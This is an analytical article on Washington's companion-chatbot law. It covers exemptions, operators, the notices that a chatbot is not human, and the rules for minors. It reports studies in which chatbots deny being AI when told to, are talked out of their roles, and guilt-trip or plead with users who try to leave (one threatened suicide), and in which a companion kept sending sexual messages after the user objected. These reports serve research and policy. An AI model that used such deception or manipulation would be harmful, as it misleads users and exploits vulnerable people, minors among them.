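
The bill as introduced exempted systems used solely for customer service, technical assistance, financial services and a few similar purposes, without further conditions. The final text still exempts bots used only for customer service, technical help, internal research and other business work, but a bot loses the exemption if it sustains a relationship and generates outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". Legislators also dropped financial services and financial education from the list, so a bank's budgeting coach must now qualify as customer service or another listed use to be exempt.

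Part of this condition nearly repeats the definition, which already includes sustaining a relationship, and Pinto and Nalaschi object that it is circular. The difference is that the definition covers a bot that *can* sustain a relationship, but a bot loses the exemption only if it actually does so. A support bot that treats every customer as new therefore keeps the exemption, whatever its underlying model could do. For a bot that remembers its customers, the exemption depends on emotional responses, and the two lawyers point out that the law doesn't specify what counts as emotional or who would measure it.

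An airline's bot that tells a passenger her flight to a funeral is canceled will certainly get an emotional response. Legislators presumably had attachment in mind rather than distress about a flight, but the law doesn't make that distinction. The January rewrites used the phrase "emotional simulation", which depends on how the bot behaves. Companies have much less control over how a user is likely to react, which is the test in the final wording.

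The condition could matter a lot for marketing. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects companies to use chatbots to build brand loyalty, and argues in *A view from DC* (2026) that such a company "may easily stray" into offering a companion chatbot. He has a point, because a bot designed to make customers fond of a brand is designed to produce feelings.

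A video game bot is exempt if it discusses only the game and "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything else unrelated to the game. The Senate's last amendment extended this exemption to gaming systems and applications, so a console's help bot can qualify too. "Cannot" is a demanding standard for a language model. Players enjoy talking characters out of their roles, even when a studio has instructed its model to stay in character. One player's success would be evidence that the bot can discuss the forbidden topics. The standard is even harder to meet if the game's story deals with depression, because a reply about the plot is also about mental health.

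A stand-alone smart speaker that works as a voice assistant is exempt if it neither sustains a relationship nor generates outputs likely to elicit emotional responses. A speaker that does either loses the exemption, while a business bot loses its exemption only if it does both. The difference may be accidental. Washington's speaker wording is the same as California's, but California's exemption for business bots has no such condition, so Washington's drafters probably added it themselves. Read strictly, the law removes the exemption from a speaker that tells a child a joke and gets a laugh, but the speaker still wouldn't be a companion chatbot unless it could also sustain a relationship.

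Talking toys don't fit this exemption well. Ruckle's slides include BubblePal, a device the size of a ping-pong ball that clips onto a stuffed animal and makes it talk. Parents can choose among 39 characters, including Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, and the maker had sold 200,000 of the devices by October 2025. BubblePal is a consumer device with a voice, but it offers a character for the child to befriend, which the speaker exemption doesn't cover.

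The introduced bill had no exemption for education. Representative Thomas's January rewrite added two. One exempted narrowly focused educational tools that don't build relationships or simulate emotions. The other excluded educational uses and educational entities in general from the definition of "operator." According to Citizen Portal's machine-written account of the committee vote, the governor's office and the Washington State PTA gave input on the change.

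The House kept only the general exclusion when it passed the bill in February. The exemption the PTA and several students requested at the February 20 hearing was narrower and covered only classroom tools that don't simulate sustained emotional companionship, according to Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill to regulate AI companion* (2026).

The exemption the Senate wrote in March gave the PTA roughly what it asked for. It covers only narrowly tailored tools in school or instructional settings that are designed solely for specific, curriculum-aligned objectives and can't provide "open-ended conversational companionship". This improved on the House wording, under which a company could have called its companion a tutor and claimed to be outside the law. A program that teaches only fractions is now exempt, but a homework helper that will also talk about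 a breakup is not, which seems right given that Raine first used ChatGPT for homework.

### Who counts as an operator

The law's duties fall on operators, defined as any person or entity that "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot for users in Washington. An operator can be any size and doesn't have to be based in the state. The introduced bill also covered anyone who "develops" a companion chatbot, but both chambers dropped that word in February. As a result, if a contractor builds a chatbot and hands it over to a client who offers it to the public, the client is an operator, but the contractor isn't one just for building it.

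The law defines a user as a person who interacts with a companion chatbot "for personal use" and isn't its operator, developer or agent. Pinto and Nalaschi conclude that the law leaves out tools for employees and tools that businesses sell to each other. Gluck says only that the phrase may exclude workplace uses. That caution makes sense because the definition depends on how someone uses the chatbot, not who pays for the account. An employee who confides in the company's assistant is arguably using it personally, and the employer arguably controls access to it.

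The definition could also cover app stores and hobbyists. A store that carries a companion app makes it available in the ordinary sense of the words, and so does a hobbyist who publishes a character on someone else's platform. A court would probably look first at the company running the service, but the text doesn't limit the definition to that company.

### The missing exemption for general-purpose models

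One general-purpose model can power thousands of products. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026) kept the introduced bill's exemption for such models. The exemption didn't apply if someone directly offered, configured or deployed a model as a companion, or if the model behaved as one. The Washington State Legislature's engrossed House text shows that the House deleted this section from its own bill in February, and the Senate didn't restore it.

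Beau Perschbacher, the governor's adviser, defended the deletion at the February 20 hearing as a way to reduce ambiguity, according to Citizen Portal. The section was ambiguous because the same model might act as a companion with one user and a spreadsheet helper with the next, and it wasn't clear whether it would then be exempt. A company with a general assistant could also have argued that its product was just the model with a text box attached. Pincus had asked senators in January to check how the section worked with the definitions, and noted that Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition had also mentioned some confusion.

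Without the section, a company that only supplies a model has to show that it isn't an operator, and it probably can. For example, Haivivi makes the toy BubblePal using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If Haivivi offers the toy to families in Washington, Haivivi is an operator. DeepSeek probably isn't, because its model has no character of its own until Haivivi gives it one, and its customer is Haivivi rather than the child.

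A supplier's defense is weakest on the words "controls access", because a supplier that can cut off a customer's connection to the model can shut the toy down, and a plaintiff could call that control. The deleted section would have given the supplier a direct answer to that argument, at least if its model didn't itself behave like a companion. Dropping "develops" partly makes up for the loss, since a plaintiff can no longer argue that whoever trained the model helped develop the chatbot. A company that supplies a model and also runs its own chatbot on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is the operator of that chatbot, so none of this helps it.

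### Six products under the definition

| Product | Covered? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant with memory | Almost certainly | Knows returning users, and people use it for far more than any exempt purpose |
| Character role-play app | Yes | Sustaining a relationship is the product |
| Shop's support bot | Usually not | Whether it remembers customers and plays on their feelings |
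| Character in a video game | Depends on the design | Whether players can get it to talk about anything else |
| Smart speaker for timers and music | No | Neither sustains a relationship nor sets out to move anyone |
| One-person wellness app | Probably, if it chats and remembers | No exemption for wellness or for small operators |

General assistants are the most important case. The governor's office named them when it announced the bill, and Kiowa County Press' *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI* listed them among the systems the bill would regulate, so reading the law to cover them wouldn't surprise anyone who followed the session. A company's best argument against that reading would be that the legislature meant something narrower, and Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* takes the exclusions as a sign that it did. But the exclusions also suggest the opposite.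 Legislators, who didn't exempt general assistants, had no reason to exempt smart speakers and support bots unless they thought the general definition might otherwise cover them.

Whether the law covers the assistant is much less certain when a user turns off its memory, for the reasons given above about sessions. The same product could then be covered only for users who leave memory on. Treating all users as covered would be simpler for the company.

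A shop's support bot is clearly exempt as a customer service bot if it only tracks parcels and handles returns. If the shop gives it a name and a sense of humor and has it ask returning customers about a wedding they mentioned earlier, it is unclear whether the exemption still applies. The bot now remembers customers and is designed to please them, and it may no longer be "only" a customer service bot because it is also used to sell. The shop can avoid this uncertainty by removing either the bot's memory of customers or its personality.

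An innkeeper in a fantasy game who runs on a language model may not meet the definition if he forgets each player at the end of the session, in which case the exemption doesn't matter. If he remembers players and can be led to discuss their depression, he is a companion chatbot. Similarly, the exemption for smart speakers no longer helps once the manufacturer adds an assistant that remembers household members and chats with them about their day, because the speaker then looks like any other general assistant.

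The law is hardest on the person running the wellness app. Suppose a single developer builds an app on another company's model, and each evening the app discusses the user's progress and encourages them to keep going. The app remembers the user, responds like a person, and offers encouragement meant to make the user feel something. The business exemption doesn't apply, because the user isn't contacting customer service or doing office work. The developer is therefore an operator with the same basic duties as OpenAI, although the cost will be a much heavier burden for the developer. A simple habit tracker that sends prewritten reminders isn't covered.

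### Did the rewrite make the law's scope any clearer?

In a January letter, the trade association CCIA objected to the bill's broad definition of "operator" and to the phrase "personal or emotion-based questions". Legislators later narrowed the definition and deleted the phrase.

CCIA's letter criticized the introduced text, but that text already addressed most of its questions about support bots, productivity tools and wellness apps. A few lines below the definition, the bill exempted systems used solely for customer service or for productivity and analysis of source information. It also would not have covered a wellness app that only responded to prompts, because such an app never asked unprompted questions.

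The final text makes all three harder to answer. The exemption for support bots and productivity tools now has a condition about relationships and emotional responses, and the wellness app no longer falls outside the law just because it waits for the user to speak first. "Relationship" is also vaguer. The three behaviors listed in the introduced bill gave the word its meaning, and legislators deleted the list without replacing it. CCIA's complaint is therefore stronger against the law than against the bill.

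There was still a good case for replacing the list of three specific behaviors with a vaguer definition, which is harder to evade. The list would have shown honest companies what the law covered, but, as Pincus explained, it would also have shown dishonest ones how to get around it. The vaguer definition leaves little doubt about most products. It covers role-play apps and general assistants with memory, and it excludes plain support bots. The doubtful cases are mostly products whose makers chose to add memory and warmth that the products could work without.

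In a February comment, after both chambers had rewritten the definition, the Reason Foundation still called the bill's definitions vague. But its examples, such as "suggestive dialogue", concern what operators must prevent in conversations with minors, not which chatbots count as companions. The law doesn't assign any agency to write rules for chatbots whose coverage is unclear, so companies will have to rely on their lawyers' best guesses until a court rules on such a case.

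## The duty to tell users that the chatbot is not human

The Washington State Legislature's final text requires operators to show users a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, or at least every hour if the operator knows the user is a minor or directs the chatbot to minors. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the notice.

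The law leaves the wording and format to the operator. "You are chatting with an AI, not a person" should be enough, and it could presumably be a pop-up, a message in the chat or, in a voice product, a spoken sentence. A permanent label is riskier, because a plaintiff could argue that a label that never changes doesn't repeat the disclosure every three hours. A plaintiff could also argue that a small label isn't conspicuous. In January 2026 Character.AI's chat screen had a permanent label that read "This is A.I.", in type so small that Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) wondered in *Disclosure By Design* whether the company had made it unobtrusive on purpose, to preserve users' immersion.

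Under the reasonable-person test in the Washington State Legislature's original bill, most adults would not have received the notice, since few people who download an app full of AI characters think they are talking to a human. The test didn't apply to known minors, but they would have received the notice only every three hours, like adults. *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the final law requires the notice in all contexts. This makes the rule easier to enforce, because nobody has to argue about what a reasonable person would have believed, but most notices will go to people who already know they are talking to a chatbot.

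### Counting the notices

Suppose an adult and a 15-year-old each chat with the chatbot from 6:00 to 10:30 p.m. without stopping, and the operator knows the 15-year-old's age. The operator must give the adult a notice at 6:00 and another by 9:00. It must give the 15-year-old a notice at 6:00, 7:00, 8:00, 9:00 and 10:00.

If they chat for the same four and a half hours, but in three 90-minute stretches separated by half-hour breaks, the minimum number of notices depends on how a break affects the interaction. The law doesn't define "interaction" or "continued interaction".

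| Effect of a break | Adult | Known 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Each return starts a new interaction | 3 | 6 |
| The interaction continues and the clock keeps running | 2 | 6 |
| The interaction continues but the clock stops during breaks | 2 | 5 |
| The clock restarts after a break, but reopening the chat doesn't start a new interaction | 1 | 4 |

The last reading would suit a company that wanted to interrupt its users as little as possible. The original bill ruled it out by requiring a notice at each new session, but legislators deleted that line, perhaps because they thought it repeated the rule about the beginning of an interaction. Morgan Lewis reads the law as requiring a notice at the start of every interaction. That is the most natural reading, and it fits the definition of a companion chatbot, which implies that one user can have several interactions with the same chatbot.

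It still doesn't settle how long a break has to be to separate one interaction from the next. Someone who messages a companion chatbot all evening, replying every twenty minutes as many people do with friends, could be having one interaction or a dozen.

The law also says "continued interaction" in the rule for all users but "continuous interaction" in the rule for minors. "Continuous" suggests chatting without a pause, so a court that gave weight to the difference might let a break interrupt the time counted toward a notice more easily for a child than for an adult. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that, and the difference, which was already in the original bill, looks like a drafting accident. A cautious company can avoid these questions by showing a notice whenever a user returns and by counting breaks as part of the hour.

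### When the user asks for a human character

The law has no exception for fiction, even if the user invented the character. If a user asks a chatbot to play Marcus, a firefighter from Tacoma, the law, read literally, requires reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from mentioning Marcus's childhood, because something artificially generated never had a childhood.

Existing companion apps produce a lot of material like this. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular apps and recorded 171 instances of human-like presentation. In 46, a character appeared able to act in the physical world, for example by proposing to go out for coffee, and in 11 the character had a past there. Profiles on Paradot, one of the five apps, list the character's job and home city.

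The largest group, 61 instances, involved emotions, desires and other inner states. Most of these probably don't break the ban, since a chatbot can say that it is an AI and that it misses the user in the same sentence. The rules for minors restrict some displays of emotion, but the law has no general ban on a chatbot claiming to be conscious. This gap is serious if other users resemble the 19 whose chat logs Jared Moore and his colleagues studied. All 19 came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and a notice that it isn't human doesn't contradict that belief.

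Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, offer a workable rule for role-play. A chatbot may answer in character when asked about its role ("Are you my girlfriend?") but must always answer truthfully when asked about its identity ("Are you a human?"). Users can then stay immersed if they want to, and still check whether they are talking to a human if they become unsure.

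An operator that adopted this rule would probably comply with most of the ban, but the ban also covers claims that nobody asked for and "any output" that conflicts with the notice. The operator's best defense is that a line in a story isn't a claim when the user knows it's a story. The phrase "reasonable measures" also helps, because it doesn't require a chatbot that never makes a mistake. But if a user in a science fiction story asks a crewmate whether he is human or an android, the operator can't tell whether the question is part of the story. The safe response is for the chatbot to step out of character for a sentence and then continue the story.

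Chatbots don't reliably disclose that they are AI without help. Gausen and colleagues asked six text models about their identity in 7,000 test cases. As plain assistants, most of the models said they were AI almost every time. Simply telling the models to be a 20-year-old woman called Jane cut the rate to under 50% in most of them. Also telling them never to say they were AI cut every model's rate to below 1.5%.

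A follow-up from the same institute, *RealityTest* (2026), tested 17 text models in roles such as companion and customer service agent. The share of direct questions that got an honest answer ranged from 8% to 92%. It was 13% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86% for its later GPT-5.1, so a developer can apparently improve this a great deal through training. Companies have since released newer models, and an operator would still have to test its own characters, because the role and the phrasing of the question both affected the results.

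The easiest measure to adopt is an extra line in the chatbot's instructions. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, told sixteen models that they were experienced neurosurgeons and asked them questions such as how they had acquired their knowledge. They acknowledged being AI in 22.7% of answers. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised this to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The specific instruction is clearly worth having, but a third of the answers still contained no acknowledgment. Diep's questions were also indirect, so these figures don't measure how often the same models would have lied if asked outright.

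An operator could add a separate program that filters out false or evasive replies to identity questions, but the filter would have trouble recognizing those questions. When *RealityTest* asked 784 people what they would write to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% of their messages asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life, with questions such as "Are you married?" People ordinarily ask characters such questions in a role-play, and a filter that interrupted each time would make the role-play unworkable. Most operators' filters will therefore probably catch the direct questions and miss many of the others.

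### Do the notices change anything?

The best evidence for the duty comes from people who would otherwise have believed they were talking to a human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German university students exchange increasingly personal answers with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers had come either from an AI model or from real people, and the researchers randomly varied what they told the students about the source. Students who thought the partner was an AI felt less close to it afterward, scoring 3.72 on a nine-step scale, compared with 4.17 for those who thought it was human. Similarly, in an experiment described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants rated AI-written replies as more empathetic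 when the label said a human had written them.

So disclosure makes some difference to people who didn't know they were talking to an AI. But the difference in Kleinert's experiment was small, and closeness to a partner labeled as an AI still rose by about a point during the conversation. The comparison group also wrongly believed that their partner was human. Most users of a companion app already know that it isn't, and reminding them may do less than correcting a mistaken belief.

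Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a notice much closer to Washington's. They had 2,610 adults discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. One group saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Compared with no banner, it had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how understood they felt, whether they thought they were in the right or whether they meant to repair the conflict. A stronger banner, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, reduced trust a little but didn't make people less convinced that they were right.

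This large experiment used almost the same wording as the law, and it's the strongest reason to expect little from the notices. It leaves some room for doubt because the participants were adults who each had one short chat, not people who had confided in the chatbot for months, and the banner stayed on screen instead of interrupting them. The researchers also didn't measure whether a reminder gets a 15-year-old to stop chatting after an hour.

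Public health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo think reminders could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that people who get attached to chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human, and often confide in them for that reason, since a chatbot won't gossip or judge. A reminder could therefore encourage more confiding and more attachment. They also fear that isolated people will feel more alone if told that their only source of support isn't human. Campos-Castillo suggested that, in the worst case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, and she pointed to a young person's final message expressing such a wish.

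The claim that users already know the chatbot is not human is well supported. The risk of suicide is much more speculative, because a user's wish to join a chatbot doesn't show that a reminder caused that wish. The argument about loneliness falls in between. Nobody seems to have tested it directly, but it concerns a large group of users. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users in which those with fewer offline relationships were more likely to use the chatbot mainly for company, and people who used it that way reported lower well-being.

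Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them, rather than an end to reminders. They expect reminders to do less harm when the conversation is less emotional. By contrast, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, argues that a single notice may not prevent attachment and that companion chatbots may need reminders particularly during emotionally charged exchanges. Without a trial, there is no good way to choose between these positions.

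Washington's law takes neither approach, because it requires notices at timed intervals. A notice could come due while a teenager is describing suicidal thoughts, and the law has no provision for postponing it. But the law sets only a maximum time between notices, so an operator can show one early, during a calmer part of the conversation, and count the next hour from then. The operator could also combine the notice with a suggestion to talk to someone such as a parent or counselor, which might make it feel less like a rejection.

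Repeated notices can cause what *The Transparency Trap* (2026) calls "warning fatigue", in which people see similar warnings so often that they start treating them as background text. A minor who chats for 90 minutes every night will get about 60 notices a month, all of which can have the same wording.

There is still a reasonable case for the duty. Notices are easy to add and don't stop anyone from using the product. They also help when users are confused about whether they are talking to a person, as happens on some companion apps. On Linky, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, users can talk both to AI characters and to each other, and the notifications don't clearly distinguish the two. The ban on claiming to be human is even easier to defend, because a user who asks should get a true answer, even after ignoring earlier notices. The notices are much harder to defend as a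 way to reduce emotional dependence, because experiments so far give little reason to think they will work.

### The proposal to ban "I" and "me"

Pincus told senators in January that a notice every three hours couldn't counter a chatbot that implies it is a person in nearly every sentence. He called first-person language the most powerful manipulative technique that chatbots use and asked legislators to add it to the list of banned techniques, but they didn't. The list isn't exhaustive, so a plaintiff could still argue that it covers first-person language, but Pincus himself expected companies to reply that the legislature hadn't intended to ban it. That reply is stronger now that legislators have considered his request and left first-person language out.

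He was right about how common the habit is. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted first-person pronouns separately because they were so much more frequent than the other signs of personhood in its tests. There is also some evidence that pronouns affect trust. Rauh and colleagues cite research in which chatbots led people to trust them by using personal pronouns, conversational conventions and role-play. But that research combines pronouns with other features, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company removed only the pronouns.

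Banning chatbots from saying "I" would probably do little to make them seem less human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, a study of more than 2,000 conversations with language models, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot's warmth and its apparent grasp of the user's state of mind predicted how human it seemed and how close people felt to it. A chatbot can be warm without saying "I". "That sounds exhausting, and you deserved better" has no first-person pronoun, and a lonely user might find it more affecting than "I can help with that." A ban would also make most role-play impossible and forbid "I'm an AI", the plainest honest answer to a user who asks whether the chatbot is human.

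## The added rules for users under 18

The law also restricts what a companion chatbot can write to minors, which affects the conversation much more directly than a notice does, even an hourly one. These restrictions apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed to minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures against sexual content and "manipulative engagement techniques".

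The introduced bill applied these rules only when the operator knew that a user was a minor. Representative Thomas's January rewrite also covered chatbots directed to minors, so a company that makes a talking toy for six-year-olds can't avoid the rules by not asking users' ages.

### When does an operator "know"?

Suppose a 14-year-old signs up for a companion app with a birth date that makes her 19, and a week later she tells the chatbot that she hates ninth grade. If no employee reads the message, does the operator know she is a minor?

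Under the January rewrites, a user's school grade would probably have counted toward what an operator "knows" about the user's age. The House substitute defined "knows" to include "all information and inferences known to an operator" about a person's age, and a school grade is information about age. The definition also covered an age the user gave in any chat the operator had a right to access, and any age the operator assigned to the user for marketing. Both chambers deleted the definition in February, and the law doesn't replace it.

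The law firm BakerHostetler, writing for Mondaq, thinks a broad reading of "knows" could cover minors who identify themselves in a chat, hint at their age in a profile or appear in other users' reports. The firm expects companies to argue for a narrower reading. In the ninth grader's case, a company could argue that its only record of her age is a birth date that would make her an adult, and that storing one sentence among billions doesn't amount to knowing what it implies.

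That is a decent defense if the company never used the sentence. It gets much weaker if the chatbot asks her a month later how ninth-grade biology is going, because the operator's system has then saved her grade and used it to make the product more appealing to her. The defense is also weak if the company's age-estimation software has already marked her account as probably a teenager's.

On February 20, the Attorney General's Office told the House committee that the test is whether the operator "knows the user is a minor", for example through self-attestation or because the product is directed to children. This is according to Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students* (2026), a machine-written summary that gives the speaker's name as Alice Palasari. Self-attestation usually means entering a birth date or ticking a box, and on that view, a girl's lie about her age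 protects the company. But if she tells the chatbot "I hate ninth grade", she has also told the operator something about herself, and the office's answer leaves room to count it. The office's view matters because the office can enforce the law, though its view wouldn't bind a judge in a private lawsuit.

The law also doesn't define "directed to minors", and Gluck notes that no agency has authority to write rules clarifying it. She thinks it may cover services whose marketing or features appeal to children. BubblePal, the device that makes a stuffed animal talk, is easier to classify than a role-play app for all ages with many cartoon characters. If a chatbot is directed to minors, the ban on manipulative techniques protects all its users, including adults, even if the operator doesn't know anyone's age.

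### Sexual content and suggestive dialogue

Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue with minors", wording that has not changed since the bill was introduced. The rule applies whether the chatbot or the teenager raises the subject. It would clearly cover the sexual messages that Juliana Peralta, the 13-year-old from Colorado, asked a Character.AI chatbot to stop sending.

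A user's objection may not be enough to stop sexual messages. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, nearly all of them between 18 and 25. One woman said her companion turned every topic into something sexual, and continued even after she told it she disliked this and argued with it. An operator that relies on users to complain to the chatbot would therefore struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures. It would need a filter that works even when the chatbot ignores the user.

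It is harder to tell what "suggestive dialogue" means. Gluck thinks it could cover a wide range of ambiguous exchanges, and the Reason Foundation expects lawsuits over tone, context and intent. Nothing in the law excludes fiction, so it might cover a flirtatious scene that a 17-year-old is writing for drama class. A plain answer about contraception shouldn't count, because it is health information, but a cautious company could easily block it too, which would harm a teenager more than losing a flirtatious chatbot would.

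### The eight manipulative techniques

The Washington State Legislature's final text describes manipulative engagement techniques as those that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user" and lists eight examples. The lines of dialogue below are invented.

| Technique | A line that would fit it | In the introduced bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | "It's been two days. Come back and tell me what's hurting." | Yes |
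| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | "You're the deepest person I've ever talked to. Don't stop now." | Yes |
| Mimicking a romantic partnership or building romantic bonds | "Good morning, boyfriend. I dreamed about you." | No, added in January |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account | "Fine, go. I'll just sit here in the dark." | Yes |
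| Promoting isolation, exclusive reliance on the chatbot or similar dependence | "Your friends don't get you. I'm all you need." | No, added in February |
| Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | "Let's not tell your mom. She'd only overreact." | No, added in February |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting a need to return often | "You don't need a night off. You do better when we talk every day." | No, added in February |
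| Soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship | "Buy me the ring, or I don't think we'll last." | No, added in February |

Three of the examples, on praise, isolation and breaks, contain the word "designed". That could make them hard to prove, since nobody at the company writes the chatbot's individual sentences. A plaintiff would probably need the chatbot's instructions, the goals the company trained it toward, or test results that the company saw and ignored. The examples on romance, secrets and spending don't have this design requirement.

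The example about distress applies only after the user indicates a wish to leave, cut down on use or delete the account. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told his companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He hadn't indicated a wish to leave, so the example wouldn't cover the same reply to a 15-year-old.

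A chatbot that avoids all eight listed techniques could still break the law, because the word "including" before the list means that other techniques count too. BakerHostetler advises companies to treat behavior as riskier the closer it comes to one of the eight, especially when a chatbot repeats borderline tactics over a long relationship. In January, when the bill had only three examples, CCIA (2026) complained that an open list left developers without a clear understanding of what the bill prohibited. The law now has eight examples. But a closed list would have had the same weakness as the original three-part definition of a companion chatbot, since a developer could get around it by inventing a ninth technique.

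CCIA's complaint is strongest where manipulation resembles ordinary conversation. Gluck warns that the example about breaks could cover many engagement patterns. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that followed everything they said with another question, which keeps people talking, as a good listener also does.

The phrase "reasonable measures" weakens the ban, though the word "including" widens it. The bill as introduced required operators to prohibit the techniques, so a single guilt-tripping reply might have been a violation. The law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prohibit them, so an operator that tests its chatbot and filters its replies has a defense if such a reply still gets through.

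The law also uses "prohibit" for these techniques but "prevent" for sexual content. A company could argue that it has prohibited a technique by instructing the model not to use it, even if the model still does. A court would probably still ask whether the instruction had a realistic chance of working, since it is hard to call a measure reasonable when the company knows it has failed.

### What happens when users say goodbye

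The best experiments on these techniques concern the moment when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a Harvard Business School working paper, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by checking whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. A company can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

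The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a chatbot and say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types, such as guilt about leaving early or a hint that the user would miss something. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

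These replies came after very short conversations with new "users", so they weren't a response to months of intimacy. The audit can't show how often real teenagers receive them. But Flourish's result helps show what counts as a reasonable measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that the result indicates such manipulation is a design choice, not an unavoidable part of an AI companion. An operator whose chatbot guilt-trips more than half of departing minors would struggle to argue that it couldn't have prevented this.

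To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each participant received a randomly assigned reply and could then leave immediately or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
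| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The paper's figure of "up to 14×" more engagement applies only to the number of messages, and the largest increase in time was about sixfold. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. In 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, some apparently because they thought it rude to leave abruptly.

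The plea is the clearest example of the simulated distress on Washington's list, but it had the smallest effect. The hint had the largest effect, yet it expresses no distress, loneliness or guilt. A court could still treat the hint as a statement designed to discourage a break, or as a prohibited technique that the list doesn't name. A company could reply that "one more thing" prolongs a conversation, not an emotional relationship.

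In a second experiment, the researchers tested the hint again on 1,160 adults from a nationally representative sample and found much the same effect after five minutes of chatting as after fifteen. This makes the result more convincing, though the same team ran both experiments and retested only one tactic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* also includes a survey of 1,137 adults who read one of the replies and rated the fictional app behind it. The plea and the arm-grabbing made people more inclined to quit the app, but the hint didn't. Companies may therefore drop the clingy replies for commercial reasons, but they have little reason to drop the hint.

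None of this shows what the tactics do to children, or whether an extra minute and a half does anyone lasting harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) plausibly predicts that pleas will work better on users who are already attached to the chatbot, and suggests that adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity develops faster than their impulse control. If so, an experiment on adults new to the chatbot would understate the effect of a plea on a lonely 15-year-old.

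Chen and Hiniker's interviews show what such tactics can look like in a longer relationship. One woman's companion told her it would kill itself if she left. She said this scared her a lot, although she knew it wasn't a real person. Another user's companion sent notifications asking why she was with her boyfriend instead of it. Interviews with sixteen volunteers can't establish how common this is, and the companion that threatened suicide was a user-made version of a mentally ill character from a book. But the threat almost exactly fits the law's example of distress at a goodbye, and an operator can't assume users will treat it as fiction.

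### Age checks or no minors at all

Some companies were separating minors from adults before the law passed. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for Americans under 18 took effect in late November 2025. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. The software uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the hours when the user is active, and it applies stricter settings to people it classifies as under 18. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age, for example with a selfie. CCIA told senators that various services give known child users stronger privacy settings by default and let parents set time limits.

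Age prediction may affect a company's legal position as well as its product. The January definition, since deleted, would have counted an age the company assigned to a user as knowledge of that user's age. The law leaves open whether an assigned age counts, but a company that has put a user on its teenage settings can hardly argue that it had no idea the user might be a teenager.

The Reason Foundation argues that the word "knows" will push operators toward age verification because there is no guidance on what a company must do to find out a user's age. It expects operators either to collect too much personal information or to restrict lawful services for everyone. Representative Penner raised a similar worry when the House committee voted on SB 5984 on February 24, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee Advances Three Bills* (2026).

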